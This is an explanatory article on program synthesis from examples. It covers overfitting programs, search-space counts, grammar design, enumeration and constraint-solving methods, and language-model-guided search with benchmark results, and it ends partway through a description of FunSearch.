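# Program synthesis from examples: searching for programs that fit, and why the results are hard to verify

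## What it means to find a program from examples

Program synthesis from examples means automatically constructing a computer program from a few inputs and their intended outputs. A spreadsheet user asks for this by typing "Hopper, G." next to "Grace Hopper" and expecting the rest of the column to follow. Researchers also call it programming by example, inductive program synthesis or program induction. It is useful because many people know exactly what a program should do but cannot write it. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) describes a linguist who can divide any sentence of her native language into its parts but cannot program a tool to do it.

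The usual method is blunt. A computer generates programs, runs each one on the examples, and keeps one whose outputs all match.

### The terms, and a small example

*Introduction to Program Synthesis* (Solar-Lezama, 2018) defines a program as a description of how to perform a computation, in a notation whose parts have well-defined meanings. By this definition, ordinary arithmetic is a very limited programming language, and `x + 1` is a program that adds one to its input. Arithmetic can be used to work out a restaurant tip, but not to find the smallest number in a list.

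Suppose a user wants a program that squares a non-negative integer and supplies three examples: 0→0, 1→1 and 2→4. An *example* is an input paired with the output it should give. The *target program* is the program whose behaviour the user wants, here `x*x`. Usually nobody has its source code, but people do have an *oracle*, which is anything that supplies the right output for an input. In a spreadsheet, the oracle is the user. In reverse engineering, it can be an old executable that still runs although its source code is lost, and in science it can be a measurement.

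The search also needs a *grammar*, the set of rules that fixes which expressions it may build. The grammar for the squaring task has five rules:

```
E → x  |  1  |  E + E  |  E − E  |  E * E
```

An expression E is the input `x`, the number 1, or two smaller expressions joined by plus, minus or times, with brackets where the grouping matters. Adding `x` and `1` gives `x+1`, multiplying that by `x` gives `(x+1)*x`, and so on without end. The *hypothesis space* is the set of all expressions the grammar can produce, and a *candidate* is a member of that space that the search has generated and may test. The grammar can express the number 2 as `1+1`, but it has no division, so the search cannot find a program that halves its input.

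A grammar made for one kind of task is a *domain-specific language*, or DSL, and its design strongly affects whether a search finds the right program. Solar-Lezama shows this with a small language for lists that has sorting, joining, extracting a sublist and recursion (a program calling itself). His single example has the list from 1 to 8 as input and the same list backwards as output. Infinitely many Python programs could match it, but the shortest match in his small language is the correct list-reversal program, because the language's designer had already ruled out most of the wrong answers.

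### The generate-and-test loop

The search starts with the grammar, the examples and an order in which to generate candidates, often the shortest first. The computer runs each candidate on the examples in turn, comparing its output with the wanted output. At the first mismatch, it drops the candidate and moves on to the next. A candidate that gives the right output on every example seen so far is a *consistent program*, and the search keeps it.

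| Candidate | Input 0 (want 0) | Input 1 (want 1) | Input 2 (want 4) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `1` | 1 | not run | not run | dropped |
| `x` | 0 | 1 | 2 | dropped |
| `x+x` | 0 | 2 | not run | dropped |
| `x*x` | 0 | 1 | 4 | consistent |
| `x*((x−1)*(x−1)+1)` | 0 | 1 | 4 | consistent |

The formula in the bottom row fits all three examples but doesn't compute the square. At 0 the leading `x` makes the product 0, at 1 the formula gives 1*(0*0+1) = 1, and at 2 it gives 2*(1*1+1) = 4. At 3 it gives 3*(2*2+1) = 15, but the square of 3 is 9. This is an *overfitting program*, which is consistent with the examples but differs from the target on inputs not yet seen. A search that tried the shortest programs first would reach `x*x` long before this formula, but one that drew candidates at random might find the longer formula first and stop there because it fits the same three examples.

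Subtracting `x*x` from the formula leaves `x*(x−1)*(x−2)`, which is zero only at 0, 1 and 2. Adding any multiple of that product to `x*x` leaves the outputs on all three examples unchanged, so even this tiny grammar contains infinitely many overfitting programs. A fourth example, 3→9, rules out the formula in the table, but `x*x` plus `x*(x−1)*(x−2)*(x−3)` fits all four. Chan and Cotterell state the general fact that any finite set of examples is consistent with infinitely many programs that disagree on other inputs.

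So the choice among programs that fit has to depend on something other than the examples. One way to choose is to try short programs first. This is a *prior*, a weighting of candidates that the designer fixes before seeing the examples. It can still pick the wrong program. If the user had given only 0→0 and 1→1, a shortest-first search would have stopped at `x`.

A candidate Python program may loop forever, and no general method can determine in advance which programs will. Chan and Cotterell therefore run every candidate under a time limit. They count a crash or an overrun as a special error output and compare it with the desired output like any other.

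In practice the loop often starts again after it has kept a program, because the user rejects some of the results. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) describes such an exchange between a user and a human expert on an Excel help forum. The user wanted to extract codes like 865-000-0000 from messy product lines. The expert's first program took the 12 characters after the first "]" and failed on a row with no bracket. The second found the first hyphen and took three characters to its left and eight to its right, but it failed on a row containing the name GEDA-MARY, which has its own hyphen. The third looked for three characters, a hyphen, three characters, a hyphen and four characters, and it satisfied the user. Each failing row was a *counterexample*, an input for which the candidate program gives the wrong output.

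Gulwani then asks why the expert did not offer a version that accepts only digits, or only codes that begin with 865. These are different programs, but they may well give identical results on every row the user had. If so, she had no reason to care which one she got.

### Examples and specifications, tests and proofs

A *specification* is a statement of what the program must do on every allowed input. Le Goues (2020), in *Lecture Notes*, puts the whole synthesis problem into one formula:

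∃P. ∀x. φ(x, P(x))

Program synthesis looks for a program P such that, for every input x, a condition φ, the specification, holds between x and the output P(x). For squaring, φ is P(x) = x·x. A specification need not include a method for computing the output. For the largest number in a list, Le Goues requires only that the output be in the list and that nothing in the list exceed it. Three examples are a much weaker specification, because the condition has to hold only for x = 0, 1 and 2 instead of for every x.

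In deductive synthesis, a computer rewrites a complete specification into a program without guessing. Each step preserves the specification's meaning, so every program along the way is correct. But Le Goues notes that writing a complete specification can be as complicated as writing the program. People with spreadsheet problems rarely try to write one. Gulwani studied help forums and found that they most often explained what they wanted with input-output examples.

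Testing and proof differ in the same way as examples and specifications. Passing a test shows that the program is right for that one input, while a proof covers every input. Another candidate from the grammar, `(x−1)*(x+1)+1`, passes the three tests, and so does the overfitting formula. The new candidate multiplies out to `x*x − 1 + 1`, which is `x*x`, and this one line of algebra proves it correct for every integer. The overfitting formula multiplies out to x³ − 2x² + 2x, which is a different polynomial.

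Every expression in this grammar is a polynomial, so multiplying out two of them always shows whether they agree on every input. Tests can also prove this if the highest power of x is known. Two polynomials with no power above the third are identical if they agree at four points, so one more test would have decided the matter. Programs in general have no such bound. A theorem that Rice published in 1953, cited by Chan and Cotterell, implies that no algorithm can take any two programs and decide whether they agree on every input.

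It is still possible to prove a particular program correct. *Formal verification* does so in machine-checked logic, though for a program with loops the proof also needs *loop invariants*, statements that hold before and after every pass through the loop. But a general-purpose checker has to settle for less. Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *CodeARC*, a benchmark of hidden Python functions, define success as agreement with the hidden function on all inputs. In practice, they measure whether a testing tool fails to find an input on which the synthesized function and the hidden one differ. They acknowledge that no such tool can be perfect.

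### From LISP to language models

The early systems wrote programs in LISP, a language built around lists. Hardy (1975), in *Synthesis of LISP Functions from Examples*, described one that inferred the function "obviously" intended (his quotation marks) by a single input-output pair. Two years later Summers, in *A Methodology for LISP Program Construction from Examples*, presented THESYS. It worked out a computation that would produce each example's output, then the conditions that separate one case from another, then a recurrence that it could turn into a recursive program, all without guessing and checking. Solar-Lezama calls the algorithm relatively brittle but still important. By his account, a revival in the 1990s faded because the results were not good enough to be practical. Gulwani's 2011 system got much further by limiting itself to a small language for text in spreadsheets. His prototype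 took under a tenth of a second on average over more than 100 problems and never needed more than four rounds with the user. Microsoft Research's *Flash Fill Gives Excel a Smart Charge* traces the work to a question somebody asked Gulwani about merging a column of first names with a column of last names. The feature, Flash Fill, came out with Excel 2013.

Large language models trained on code have made synthesis less dependent on small languages, since they can propose candidates directly in Python. Chaudhuri, in *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, describes AlphaCode, which generates programs for competition problems, groups those that behave alike on test inputs, and picks one from each group. Working from examples without any description proved harder. The best of the 18 models that Wei and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o3-mini, recovered 52.7% of 1,114 hidden functions when it could not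 see their names. Those models date from early 2025. On the same benchmark, Chan and Cotterell have since gained up to 22 percentage points over a plain language-model agent, partly by choosing more carefully which inputs to ask about. A written description helps a great deal. In *DatalogBench* (2026), a test of writing queries in the logic language Datalog, Claude Opus 5 reached 75.7% with a description and one example, while older-style synthesizers working from examples alone reached at most 36.0%. The language models had more information, so the gap does not show which search method is better. Without an example, about a fifth of the programs that the six tested models wrote still compiled but computed the wrong thing.

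### Three separate questions

Solar-Lezama divides the subject into two challenges: finding a program that matches the observations, and knowing whether it is the one the user wanted. A further question is whether anybody knows why the program works. It is possible to succeed at one of these without the others, and this happens more often than one might expect.

Whether a search can find a program that fits the examples depends on how many candidates there are and how efficiently the computer goes through them. `x*x` is easy to find because it is among the shortest expressions in its grammar, but the number of candidates grows steeply with length. A failed search is easy to recognize because it runs out of time and returns nothing.

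It is harder to tell whether the program is right on other inputs, because a wrong program can look right until somebody tries an input that exposes the error. The overfitting formula passes every example, and its wrong answer of 15 appears only when a user enters 3. Chan and Cotterell specify which other inputs matter with an input distribution, the population of inputs on which agreement counts. The *generalisation error* is then the probability that the program is wrong on an input drawn from that population. The overfitting formula has an error of zero for someone who will only square 0, 1 and 2.

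Gulwani tells a success story that is this early literature's best illustration of the question of why a program works. His colleague Ben Zorn had a list of web links with their weekly page hits and wanted the hits only for links in a "pictures" directory. He gave examples in which the output was the hit count for those links and 0 for the rest. The tool filled in the column correctly, which surprised Gulwani because nobody had given it the word "pictures" to search for. When he read the program, he found that it counted slashes. Every link in the pictures directory had six, and no other link did.

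The program made no mistakes on that list, but only because of how someone had nested the folders. A photograph stored one level higher would have scored 0. Gulwani could spot this because the program was one line long and written in a language he had designed. The examples didn't help, since an example gives an answer without the steps that produce it. Solar-Lezama contrasts factorial(6) = 720, which is all that programming by example provides, with a demonstration that spells out 6 * (5 * (4 * (3 * (2 * 1)))).

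A program can also be correct on every input without its user knowing why. For example, `(x−1)*(x+1)+1` squares every integer, but a search could return it after checking only 0, 1 and 2, without doing the algebra that explains why it works.

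## How many candidate programs there are

`x*x` has one operator. The factored program `(x−1)*(x+1)+1`, which also squares every integer, has four, and the overfitting formula `x*((x−1)*(x−1)+1)` has five. Operators are a handy measure of length in the example grammar, because an exact formula gives the number of expressions with k of them:

Catalan(k) · 3^k · 2^(k+1)

### Where the three factors come from

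Each operator joins two expressions into one, so an expression with k operators has k + 1 leaves, the places that hold an `x` or a `1`. The two choices for each leaf give the factor 2^(k+1), and the three choices for each operator give 3^k.

The Catalan number counts the ways to bracket the leaves. Two operators allow two bracketings, (a∘b)∘c and a∘(b∘c), where ∘ stands for any operator. Three operators allow five, because the operator applied last can have the other two both to its left (two bracketings), both to its right (two more) or one on each side (one). The same splitting works for any number of operators k and leads to Catalan(k) = (2k)! / (k!·(k+1)!).

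| Operators k | Bracketings | Operator choices | Leaf choices | Expressions | One pass at a million tests a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | under a second |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 12 | under a second |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 | 144 | under a second |
| 3 | 5 | 27 | 16 | 2,160 | under a second |
| 4 | 14 | 81 | 32 | 36,288 | under a second |
| 5 | 42 | 243 | 64 | 653,184 | under a second |
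| 10 | 16,796 | 59,049 | 2,048 | about 2·10^12 | about 23 days |
| 15 | 9,694,845 | 14,348,907 | 65,536 | about 9·10^18 | about 290,000 years |

The rows from 0 to 5 add up to 691,790 expressions, which a computer gets through in less than a second. Each further operator multiplies the count by 3 for the new operator, by 2 for the new leaf, and by a number that climbs towards 4 for the extra bracketings, so the total factor per operator approaches 24.

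Faster hardware helps only a little. A machine a thousand times faster would finish the twelve-operator expressions in about ten days, but it would need more than seven months for the thirteen-operator ones. A program with fifteen operators is still short, since just multiplying sixteen copies of `x` together takes that many.

### The cost of drawing at random

Suppose the computer draws five-operator expressions at random, all equally likely, until it draws one particular text. With N expressions to draw from, each draw succeeds with probability 1/N. Let T be the average number of draws needed. The computer always makes a first draw, and with probability 1 − 1/N that draw fails and it needs T more on average, so T = 1 + (1 − 1/N)·T, which gives T = N. Here, that is 653,184 draws. After that many draws, there is still a 37% chance of having missed the text, because random draws can repeat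 earlier ones. A systematic search tests each expression only once, so it needs about N/2 tests on average and N at most.

Making all expressions equally likely also takes some care. The obvious method is to start from E and apply one of the grammar's five rules at random until nothing remains to expand. This produces `x*x` once in 125 attempts, since it needs the multiplication rule and then the rule for `x` twice, and it produces any particular long expression far less often. A third of the attempts never finish, because three of the five rules replace one unfinished piece with two. So a generator can have a strong prior even if nobody designed it to have one.

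### Many texts, one function

The table counts program texts, but users care about what a program computes. Different texts can compute the same function. The 12 one-operator expressions compute only 9 functions, because `x+1` equals `1+x`, `x−x` equals `1−1`, and `x*1` equals `1*x`. The 144 two-operator expressions compute only 27 functions.

The gap widens as formulas get longer. *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira, 2022) generated every formula of up to ten symbols from a set of eight (a variable, an adjustable constant, the reciprocal, the four arithmetic operations and powers) to find those that best fit astronomical data. This produced 5.2 million valid formulas but only 134,234 different functions, or about 39 formulas per function. The paper's standard of sameness is slightly looser than the one above, because it merges formulas that become identical once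 the constants are fitted to data, such as θ₀ + θ₁x and θ₁ + θ₀x. Its simplification software also misses some duplicates. *Exhaustive Symbolic Integration* (Desmond, 2026) used the same symbols and length limit, compared the surviving formulas numerically at 60 random points to find duplicates, and dropped those without an `x`, which left 77,053.

Identifying duplicate candidates can take more computation than generating the candidates. Desmond reports that for formulas of nine symbols with a richer set of operators, generating 56 million candidates took about 20 processor-hours, and identifying the duplicates then took several days on tens of processor cores.

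*Generating correct code for your programmers* (Peleg, 2025) distinguishes programs that agree on every possible input from programs that agree on the inputs the user cares about. The second kind of sameness is weaker and takes much less computation to check. Peleg joins `x`, `y`, 0 and 1 with at most one plus or times to get 36 expressions, which produce only 13 different pairs of outputs on the paper's two examples. By the weaker standard, `x*x` and the overfitting formula are the same program for a user who supplied only 0, 1 and 2.

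### Why duplicates help a random search

Duplicates are mostly wasted work in a systematic search, and pruning them is one of the main ways to speed it up. They help a random search, because any expression that computes the right function will do. Only one of the 12 one-operator expressions squares `x`. Six of the 144 two-operator expressions do: `x*x` multiplied by 1 on either side, and four versions that multiply one of the factors by 1 first. Of the 2,160 three-operator expressions, 80 do. Drawing at random from those 2,160, a search takes 2,160 draws on average to find one particular expression, but only 27 to find any that squares `x`.

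This works so well because squaring is simple. Adding `x−x` or multiplying by 1 lengthens an expression without changing what it computes, so a function with a very short expression also has many slightly longer ones. Of the 144 two-operator expressions, 18 compute `x` and 14 compute zero, but only `x*x−1` computes x² − 1. If a function's shortest expression has fifteen operators, there is no room for padding at that length, and the only other fifteen-operator versions are trivial rearrangements.

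Duplicates of a function fit the data equally well but can take different amounts of information to write down, so *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (2025) keeps them in the final ranking.

### Counting behaviours directly

There are infinitely many polynomials, so behaviours are easier to count for Boolean functions, which are finite in number for any fixed number of inputs. A Boolean function takes n inputs, each true or false, and returns true or false. The inputs can be set in 2^n ways, and the function can return either answer for each, so there are 2^(2^n) functions. That makes 16 functions of two inputs, 256 of three, about 4.3 billion of five and about 3·10^38 of seven.

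If a user gives examples for m different rows, 2^(2^n − m) functions fit them, because the examples fix m answers and leave the rest free. For any row the user has not covered, each fitting function that returns true there has exactly one partner that returns false there and agrees with it on every other row. The partner also fits the examples, so half of the remaining functions return true on that row and half return false. Even if a user gives seven of the eight rows of a three-input function, two functions remain, and they disagree on the eighth row. Vidal concludes in the lecture slide *Unbiased Learner* that a learner with no restriction on its hypotheses has to see every possible example.

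Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, gave learners 64 of the 128 rows in the truth table of a seven-input function and tested them on the other 64. About 2·10^19 functions fit any such set of examples. A learner that chose uniformly among them did no better than chance. When the target was simple, neural networks that strongly favour simple functions did much better, and networks that favour them less strongly did significantly worse than those. Both kinds of network did badly when the target was very complex.

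To generalize, a learner must therefore favor some functions over others in a way that suits the target. Mingard and colleagues point out that these learners all perform equally badly when averaged over all possible targets.

Drawing expressions at random favours simple functions, because more expressions compute them. Daxner, Genitrini and colleagues (2014) prove a precise version of this in *The relation between tree size complexity and probability for Boolean functions*. They consider random expressions made of AND, OR, the n variables and their negations. As the expressions get longer, the share that computes a given function f approaches a positive limit. For large n, this limit is within constant factors of 1/n^L(f), where L(f) is the number of symbols in the smallest expression for f, except that L(f) is set to 0 for the two constant functions and 2 for a single variable. Exclusive-or,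 which is true when exactly one of two variables is true, needs seven symbols, so its share shrinks like 1/n^7 as n grows, while that of a single variable shrinks like 1/n². The share of the always-true function does not shrink towards zero, although it is only one of 2^(2^n) functions.

The half-and-half result therefore assumes a uniform choice among functions. A uniform choice among program texts already favours simple functions, and a shortest-first search does so more explicitly.

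### What a narrower grammar buys

Restricting the grammar is a stronger kind of preference, since it gives the excluded programs no weight. Some restrictions remove only redundant programs. Solar-Lezama gives the example of a sum of four terms, which a grammar with the rule expr + expr can bracket in five ways. If the rule lets only the right-hand side grow, one bracketing remains, and the grammar can still express every sum.

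Other restrictions remove behaviours as well as texts. Removing subtraction from the example grammar leaves 2^k operator choices instead of 3^k. One pass through the ten-operator expressions then takes about ten hours instead of 23 days, and one through the fifteen-operator expressions takes about 660 years instead of 290,000.

Without subtraction, the examples 1→1 and 2→4 also rule out every function except the square, whereas infinitely many others fit them in the full grammar. Every expression in the smaller grammar multiplies out to a sum of powers of x with whole-number coefficients that are never negative. The example 1→1 forces the coefficients to add up to 1, which leaves a single power of x, and 2→4 then forces that power to be x². However, no program in the smaller grammar can subtract one from a number.

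A good DSL also adds useful operators. In the original grammar, x^16 needs sixteen leaves and so fifteen operators, which puts it in the 290,000-year row of the table. If the designer adds a squaring operator, four nested squarings produce x^16. The enlarged grammar has only 56,842 expressions with up to four operators, and a computer can test them all in about a twentieth of a second. But the new operator also adds candidates, which slows every search for a target that doesn't involve squaring. In Desmond's counts, adding the square root, square and exponential to a set that already had the logarithm raised the number of distinct functions with up to eight symbols from 21,214 to 222,838.

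Mingard and colleagues tested both sides of the trade-off by discarding every function above a chosen level of complexity. This time the learners saw 100 of the 128 rows. When the limit was below the target's own complexity, they typically could not fit the examples. The error on the remaining rows was lowest when the limit equalled the target's complexity. As the limit rose above that point, the error of the learner with no preference grew steadily, but the error of the networks with a strong preference for simplicity hardly changed. A good prior can thus give much of the benefit of a tight restriction without the risk of excluding the target, which matters because a designer rarely knows the target's complexity in advance.

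### When the target is not in the space

*Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, by Alur, Bodik and colleagues, gives a small example in which the choice of grammar can exclude every solution. The task is to find a function of two integers that gives the same result when the inputs are swapped and is never smaller than its first input. Returning the larger input satisfies both conditions. If the grammar allows only sums of `x`, `y` and constants, there is no solution. Every such sum has the form ax + by + c, and giving the same result after a swap requires a = b. If a is zero, the result is a constant, and some x exceeds it. If a is not zero, some choice of y makes the result smaller than x. A grammar with comparisons and if-then-else but no addition does contain a solution, which returns x if x ≥ y and y otherwise.

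Alur and colleagues start from a full specification, which makes it possible to prove that no solution exists. With examples alone, the lack of a solution is harder to notice. Suppose a user of the squaring grammar wants the absolute value, which no polynomial computes for all integers, and supplies 0→0, 1→1 and 2→2. A shortest-first search returns `x`, which fits all three examples but is wrong for every negative number. If the user then adds −1→1, no expression in the grammar fits all four. Testing candidates cannot reveal this, since there are always longer ones left to try, so the search runs until somebody stops it.

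The designers of a search therefore have to choose between the two options that *Symbolic Regression by Exhaustive Search* (2021) contrasts, a complete search of an incomplete space and an incomplete search of a nearly complete one. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, proposed that the learning system should extend its own language when the existing one cannot describe the target. The system can then express programs it previously excluded, but the search takes longer. Adding division and the number 2 to the example grammar increases the search time for ten operators from 23 days to about 99 years. The extra candidates also include wrong programs as well as right ones, so a richer space can even yield fewer correct patches in automatic bug repair.

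## How the search is carried out

A computer would need about 290,000 years to test every fifteen-operator expression in the squaring grammar, so a practical search has to skip nearly all of them. Search methods differ mainly in which expressions they skip and what the user must provide to make that possible.

### Random changes guided by a score

Stochastic search changes one candidate expression a little at a time and favours changes that make it fit more examples. This lets it build on what a candidate already gets right, whereas a search that draws whole expressions at random starts over with each draw. Alur and colleagues built a version in 2013 that takes a grammar and some examples as input. On the squaring task, it would work as follows.

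The computer starts from a random expression of some fixed length, say `x+x`. This outputs 0, 2 and 4, so it fails one of the three examples. The computer then picks a part of the expression at random and replaces it with a random part of the same length. `x+x` has three parts, the whole sum and its two leaves, and there are 12 one-operator expressions that could replace the whole sum, so a step proposes `x*x` with probability 1/36. Each candidate has the score e^(−C/2), where C is the number of examples it fails, and the computer accepts a change with probability

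min(1, new score / old score)

The computer always accepts `x*x`, which fits all three examples. It accepts `x+1`, which fails all three, with probability e^(−1), or about 37%. It accepts some bad changes because it could otherwise get stuck on a candidate that no single change improves. It also occasionally switches to slightly longer or shorter expressions, since nobody knows the target's length in advance.

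Genetic programming does the same with a population of programs. In each generation, the computer runs every program, discards many of the low scorers and refills the population with altered copies of the others. Some alterations are random replacements like the one above. Others are crossovers, which move a piece of one program into another. For example, putting the `x` from `x+1` in place of the `1` in `x*1` gives `x*x`. The search returns its best scorer, which may still fail some examples if time runs out.

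Stochastic search depends on a score that rises as the search gets closer to the target, but the number of examples passed often doesn't rise this way. `x` and `x+x` each pass two of the three squaring examples, so they get the same score even if one is a better starting point. Alur and colleagues found that systematic enumeration beat stochastic search on all but two benchmarks. They suggest that good pruning rules may be easier to devise than a good score, but warn that their solvers were immature.

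### Building up from small expressions

Bottom-up enumeration takes a grammar and examples as inputs. The computer stores the smallest expressions first, then combines stored expressions into larger ones. It runs each new expression on the examples immediately and discards it if its outputs match those of a stored expression. This pruning rule, called *observational equivalence*, keeps one expression for each pattern of outputs on the examples.

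| Expression | Outputs on 0, 1, 2 | Action |
|---|---|---|
| `x` | 0, 1, 2 | store |
| `1` | 1, 1, 1 | store |
| `x+x` | 0, 2, 4 | store |
| `x+1` | 1, 2, 3 | store |
| `1+x` | 1, 2, 3 | drop, same as `x+1` |
| `1+1` | 2, 2, 2 | store |
| `x−x` | 0, 0, 0 | store |
| `x−1` | −1, 0, 1 | store |
| `1−x` | 1, 0, −1 | store |
| `1−1` | 0, 0, 0 | drop, same as `x−x` |
| `x*x` | 0, 1, 4 | return, fits all examples |

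The search finds `x*x` on the eleventh try, too early for the pruning to matter. For a longer target, pruning would soon save work, because the search never builds on an expression it has dropped. It keeps only seven of the 12 one-operator expressions, so it can form 84 two-operator expressions instead of 144. Only 18 of those 84 produce new outputs, which leaves 363 three-operator expressions to try instead of 2,160. When Alur and colleagues used the method to find a program that returns the larger of two integers, it enumerated about 200 expressions, stored about 80 and sent only five to the slower tool that checks a candidate against a full specification.

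However, the search may keep the wrong expression. Suppose a user wants x² + 2 and supplies the examples 0→2 and 1→3. Because 0 and 1 equal their own squares, `x*x` has the same outputs as `x` on these examples, and the search drops it. The search then returns `x+(1+1)`, which fits both examples but is overfitted to them. The user adds 2→6 as a counterexample. The correct program is `(x*x)+(1+1)`, but the search has already discarded `x*x`. If it simply carried on, it could still build the square another way, such as `x*(x+1)−x`, but in the smaller grammar without subtraction it would never find the target.

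This is why Alur and colleagues restart the enumeration after each new counterexample. In this example, there are 158 expressions with up to two operators. A search that compared them only on 0 and 1 would keep 18, all of them straight lines. With 2 as a third input, it would keep 27, including the ones with squares.

Peleg lists two other drawbacks. The grammar has to contain every constant the program might need, because a computer can't run an expression with an unspecified number in it. Expressions also must not have side effects, such as changing a variable, because the output of such an expression doesn't describe everything it does.

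### Storing many programs at once

A search can also work backwards from the wanted output. In one of Peleg's examples, the program must turn 2 into 4 and 5 into 10, and the search has settled on the form x + □, where □ is a hole. Subtracting x from each output shows that the hole must turn 2 into 2 and 5 into 5, which is an easier problem than the original. The same reasoning can rule out a whole family of programs. For example, no program that applies the same operation to every element of a list can turn [1, 1] into [4, 5].

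Version-space methods work backwards in this way and keep every program they find that fits the examples. The set of all such programs is called a *version space*, and the methods store it in a form where programs share their common parts. Gulwani's spreadsheet tool uses this approach.

In a very simple language, a program joins pieces of text, and each piece is either fixed text or a copy of the characters at fixed positions in the input. To find the programs that turn "Grace Hopper" into "Hopper, G.", the computer lists the ways to produce each of the 55 stretches of consecutive characters in the ten-character output. "Hopper" could be fixed text or a copy of characters 7 to 12, but the comma has to be fixed text because the input has none. The list has 82 entries. Any chain of entries that covers the output from beginning to end is a program that fits the example, and there are 22,269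 such chains.

If the user adds "David Parnas" → "Parnas, D.", the computer can continue from the programs it already has, keeping only what works for both names. It drops the fixed text "Hopper" and keeps the copy of characters 7 to 12. The 96 remaining programs differ only in how they divide the output and whether they copy the space or supply it as fixed text. A third example, "Ada Lovelace" → "Lovelace, A.", leaves no programs, because the surname starts at a different position. This proves that no program in the language fits all three examples, whereas the search for an absolute value among polynomials would have run forever. Gulwani's actual language handles such names because it can describe a position by the text around it.

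The search returns the full set of programs consistent with the examples, and the tool still needs a ranking to pick one. The main weakness is that backward reasoning works only for operators with few possible inputs for each output. A ten-character text can be cut in two at only nine places, but infinitely many pairs of integers add up to 4, so the method suits spreadsheet text far better than arithmetic.

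### Solving for the missing parts

Constraint solving starts from a program with holes. Peleg uses the form (□*□)+□, where the first two holes stand for variables and the third for a number. The examples are x = 6, y = 8 → 49 and x = 4, y = 7 → 29. An SMT solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy logical and arithmetic conditions, can fill the holes to give x*y + 1.

For the squaring task, a designer might supply the form a·x² + b·x + c. The three examples then become three equations:

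c = 0, a + b + c = 1, 4a + 2b + c = 4

Their only solution is a = 1 and b = c = 0, so the solver finds x² without testing candidates one by one. But if the designer also allows a cubic term d·x³, any value of d works, with a = 1 − 3d and b = 2d. Setting d = 0 gives the square, and d = 1 gives the overfitting formula x³ − 2x² + 2x. Both fit the examples, so the solver could return either.

Alur and colleagues also tried this when the form of the program was unknown. They gave the solver a set of operators and had it search for a way to connect them. If no arrangement fitted, they added one more of each operator and started again. This solver failed to finish 29 of 57 bit-manipulation benchmarks within five minutes. Sketch, a more specialized constraint-based system, failed on 11, and plain enumeration failed on fewer than that. Sketch did better than enumeration at finding an element in a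 sorted list, handling lists of seven elements while enumeration handled only four. Solvers also have an advantage when a program needs an unusual constant. Alur and colleagues had some evidence that their solver could find one among all 2^32 possible values with little extra work, while an enumerator would have to try them one at a time.

In *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026) replace the solver with gradient descent, the step-by-step error reduction used to train neural networks. Their system learns its own instruction set and an interpreter whose output changes smoothly as the program changes. It guesses a program, then adjusts it to reduce the error on the examples. They note that methods of this kind often stop adjusting early to avoid settling on a program that fits the examples but doesn't generalize.

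### Language models as proposers

A language model can propose whole programs from a description, examples or both. The computer runs each program, and if the program fails, the model gets the error message or the wrong outputs and tries again.

*DatalogBench* tests program synthesis on 136 tasks. Six language models each received a question in English and the names and types of the data tables. In some runs they also received a description of the tables or one worked example. A program counted as correct only if its output was exactly right on test inputs the model had not seen. Two coding agents, which can run tools and revise their work, took the same test. For reference, the benchmark also includes three symbolic synthesizers, which search without a language model. They received one example but no question, and had five minutes per task.

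| System | What it received | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, one attempt | question and table types | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, one attempt | question, table types and one example | 75.7% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, up to four attempts | question, table types and feedback from one example | 86.8% |
| EGS (guided by examples) | one example | 36.0% |
| GenSynth (genetic search) | one example | 25.4% |
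| ProSynth (guided by counterexamples) | one example | 8.1% |

The 36.0% is generous in one respect, because the test inputs included the example the symbolic tools had learned from, and about two-fifths of the tasks had no other test. Even so, EGS returned rules for 80 tasks and got only 49 right. However, the tools were at a disadvantage because they were not given the question, which often resolves ambiguities in a single example.

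The coding agents overfitted too. In each run, about 130 of an agent's programs passed the example used for feedback, but 15 to 17 of those failed on the hidden inputs.

Different models also make the same mistakes. Datalog's `contains` function takes the text to look for as its first argument and the text to search as its second. Across three tasks that use this function or a similar one, 37 of the 132 calls reversed the arguments, and five of the six models made the error. One program was otherwise correct, so it compiled and ran but returned nothing. Asking the model again may not help much when the error comes from patterns it learned from other programming languages.

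*NARCISSUS* (Hinnerichs, Dumančić and Yorke-Smith, 2026) uses a model's proposed programs to guide a grammar search instead of accepting or rejecting them whole. The model makes a handful of proposals, all before the search starts. The system puts a hole in place of any piece that breaks the grammar, and it adds fragments that recur in the proposals to the grammar as ready-made parts. It then runs an ordinary genetic or bottom-up search that favours grammar rules the proposals used in the same context. If most proposals finish by adding a full stop, for example, the search favours adding one at the end of a program but not elsewhere. It also favours fragments that many proposals contain and programs about as long as the proposals. Every rule gets a fixed minimum score, so bad proposals can delay the search but cannot exclude the answer.

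The biggest gain came on ARC, a set of visual puzzles where the solver must infer how one coloured grid turns into another. The grammar has 320 rules, and each search was limited to a million programs or five minutes. Out of 100 tasks, unguided search solved 4, the model's own valid proposals solved 13, and Narcissus solved 40. Older guidance that only counts how often the proposals use each rule solved 10 or 12, depending on the search method. On 587 bit-manipulation tasks, where the proposals were poor, Narcissus solved 350 and unguided search solved 302. The older guidance solved only 57 or 102, because it placed programs that use rules missing from the proposals too late in the search to be reached.

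Hinnerichs and colleagues count a task as solved when the program matches all the given examples, which is a weaker test than the hidden inputs in *DatalogBench*. The proposals also came from small or older models. Even so, the experiment shows that mostly wrong proposals can contain enough correct structure to make a search several times more successful.

### Evolving programs against a score

When a problem has no examples to match but a computer can easily measure how good an answer is, evolutionary search uses that measurement instead. It also uses a language model to change the programs, rather than mutating them at random.

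Google DeepMind's FunSearch established the pattern. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applied it to cap sets. A cap set is a set of points, no three of them on a line, in a grid with three positions in each dimension. Mathematicians want the largest one possible, and in eight dimensions there are around 3^1600 possibilities to search. The researchers wrote a fixed program that adds points one at a time, always taking the highest-priority point the rules still allow. The language model only had to write the function that assigns the priorities.

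The loop has four parts:

1. A database holds the population of programs with their scores. It divides them into separate groups, or islands, so that one early success does not take over everything. From time to time, the system empties the worst half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of a top program from a surviving island.
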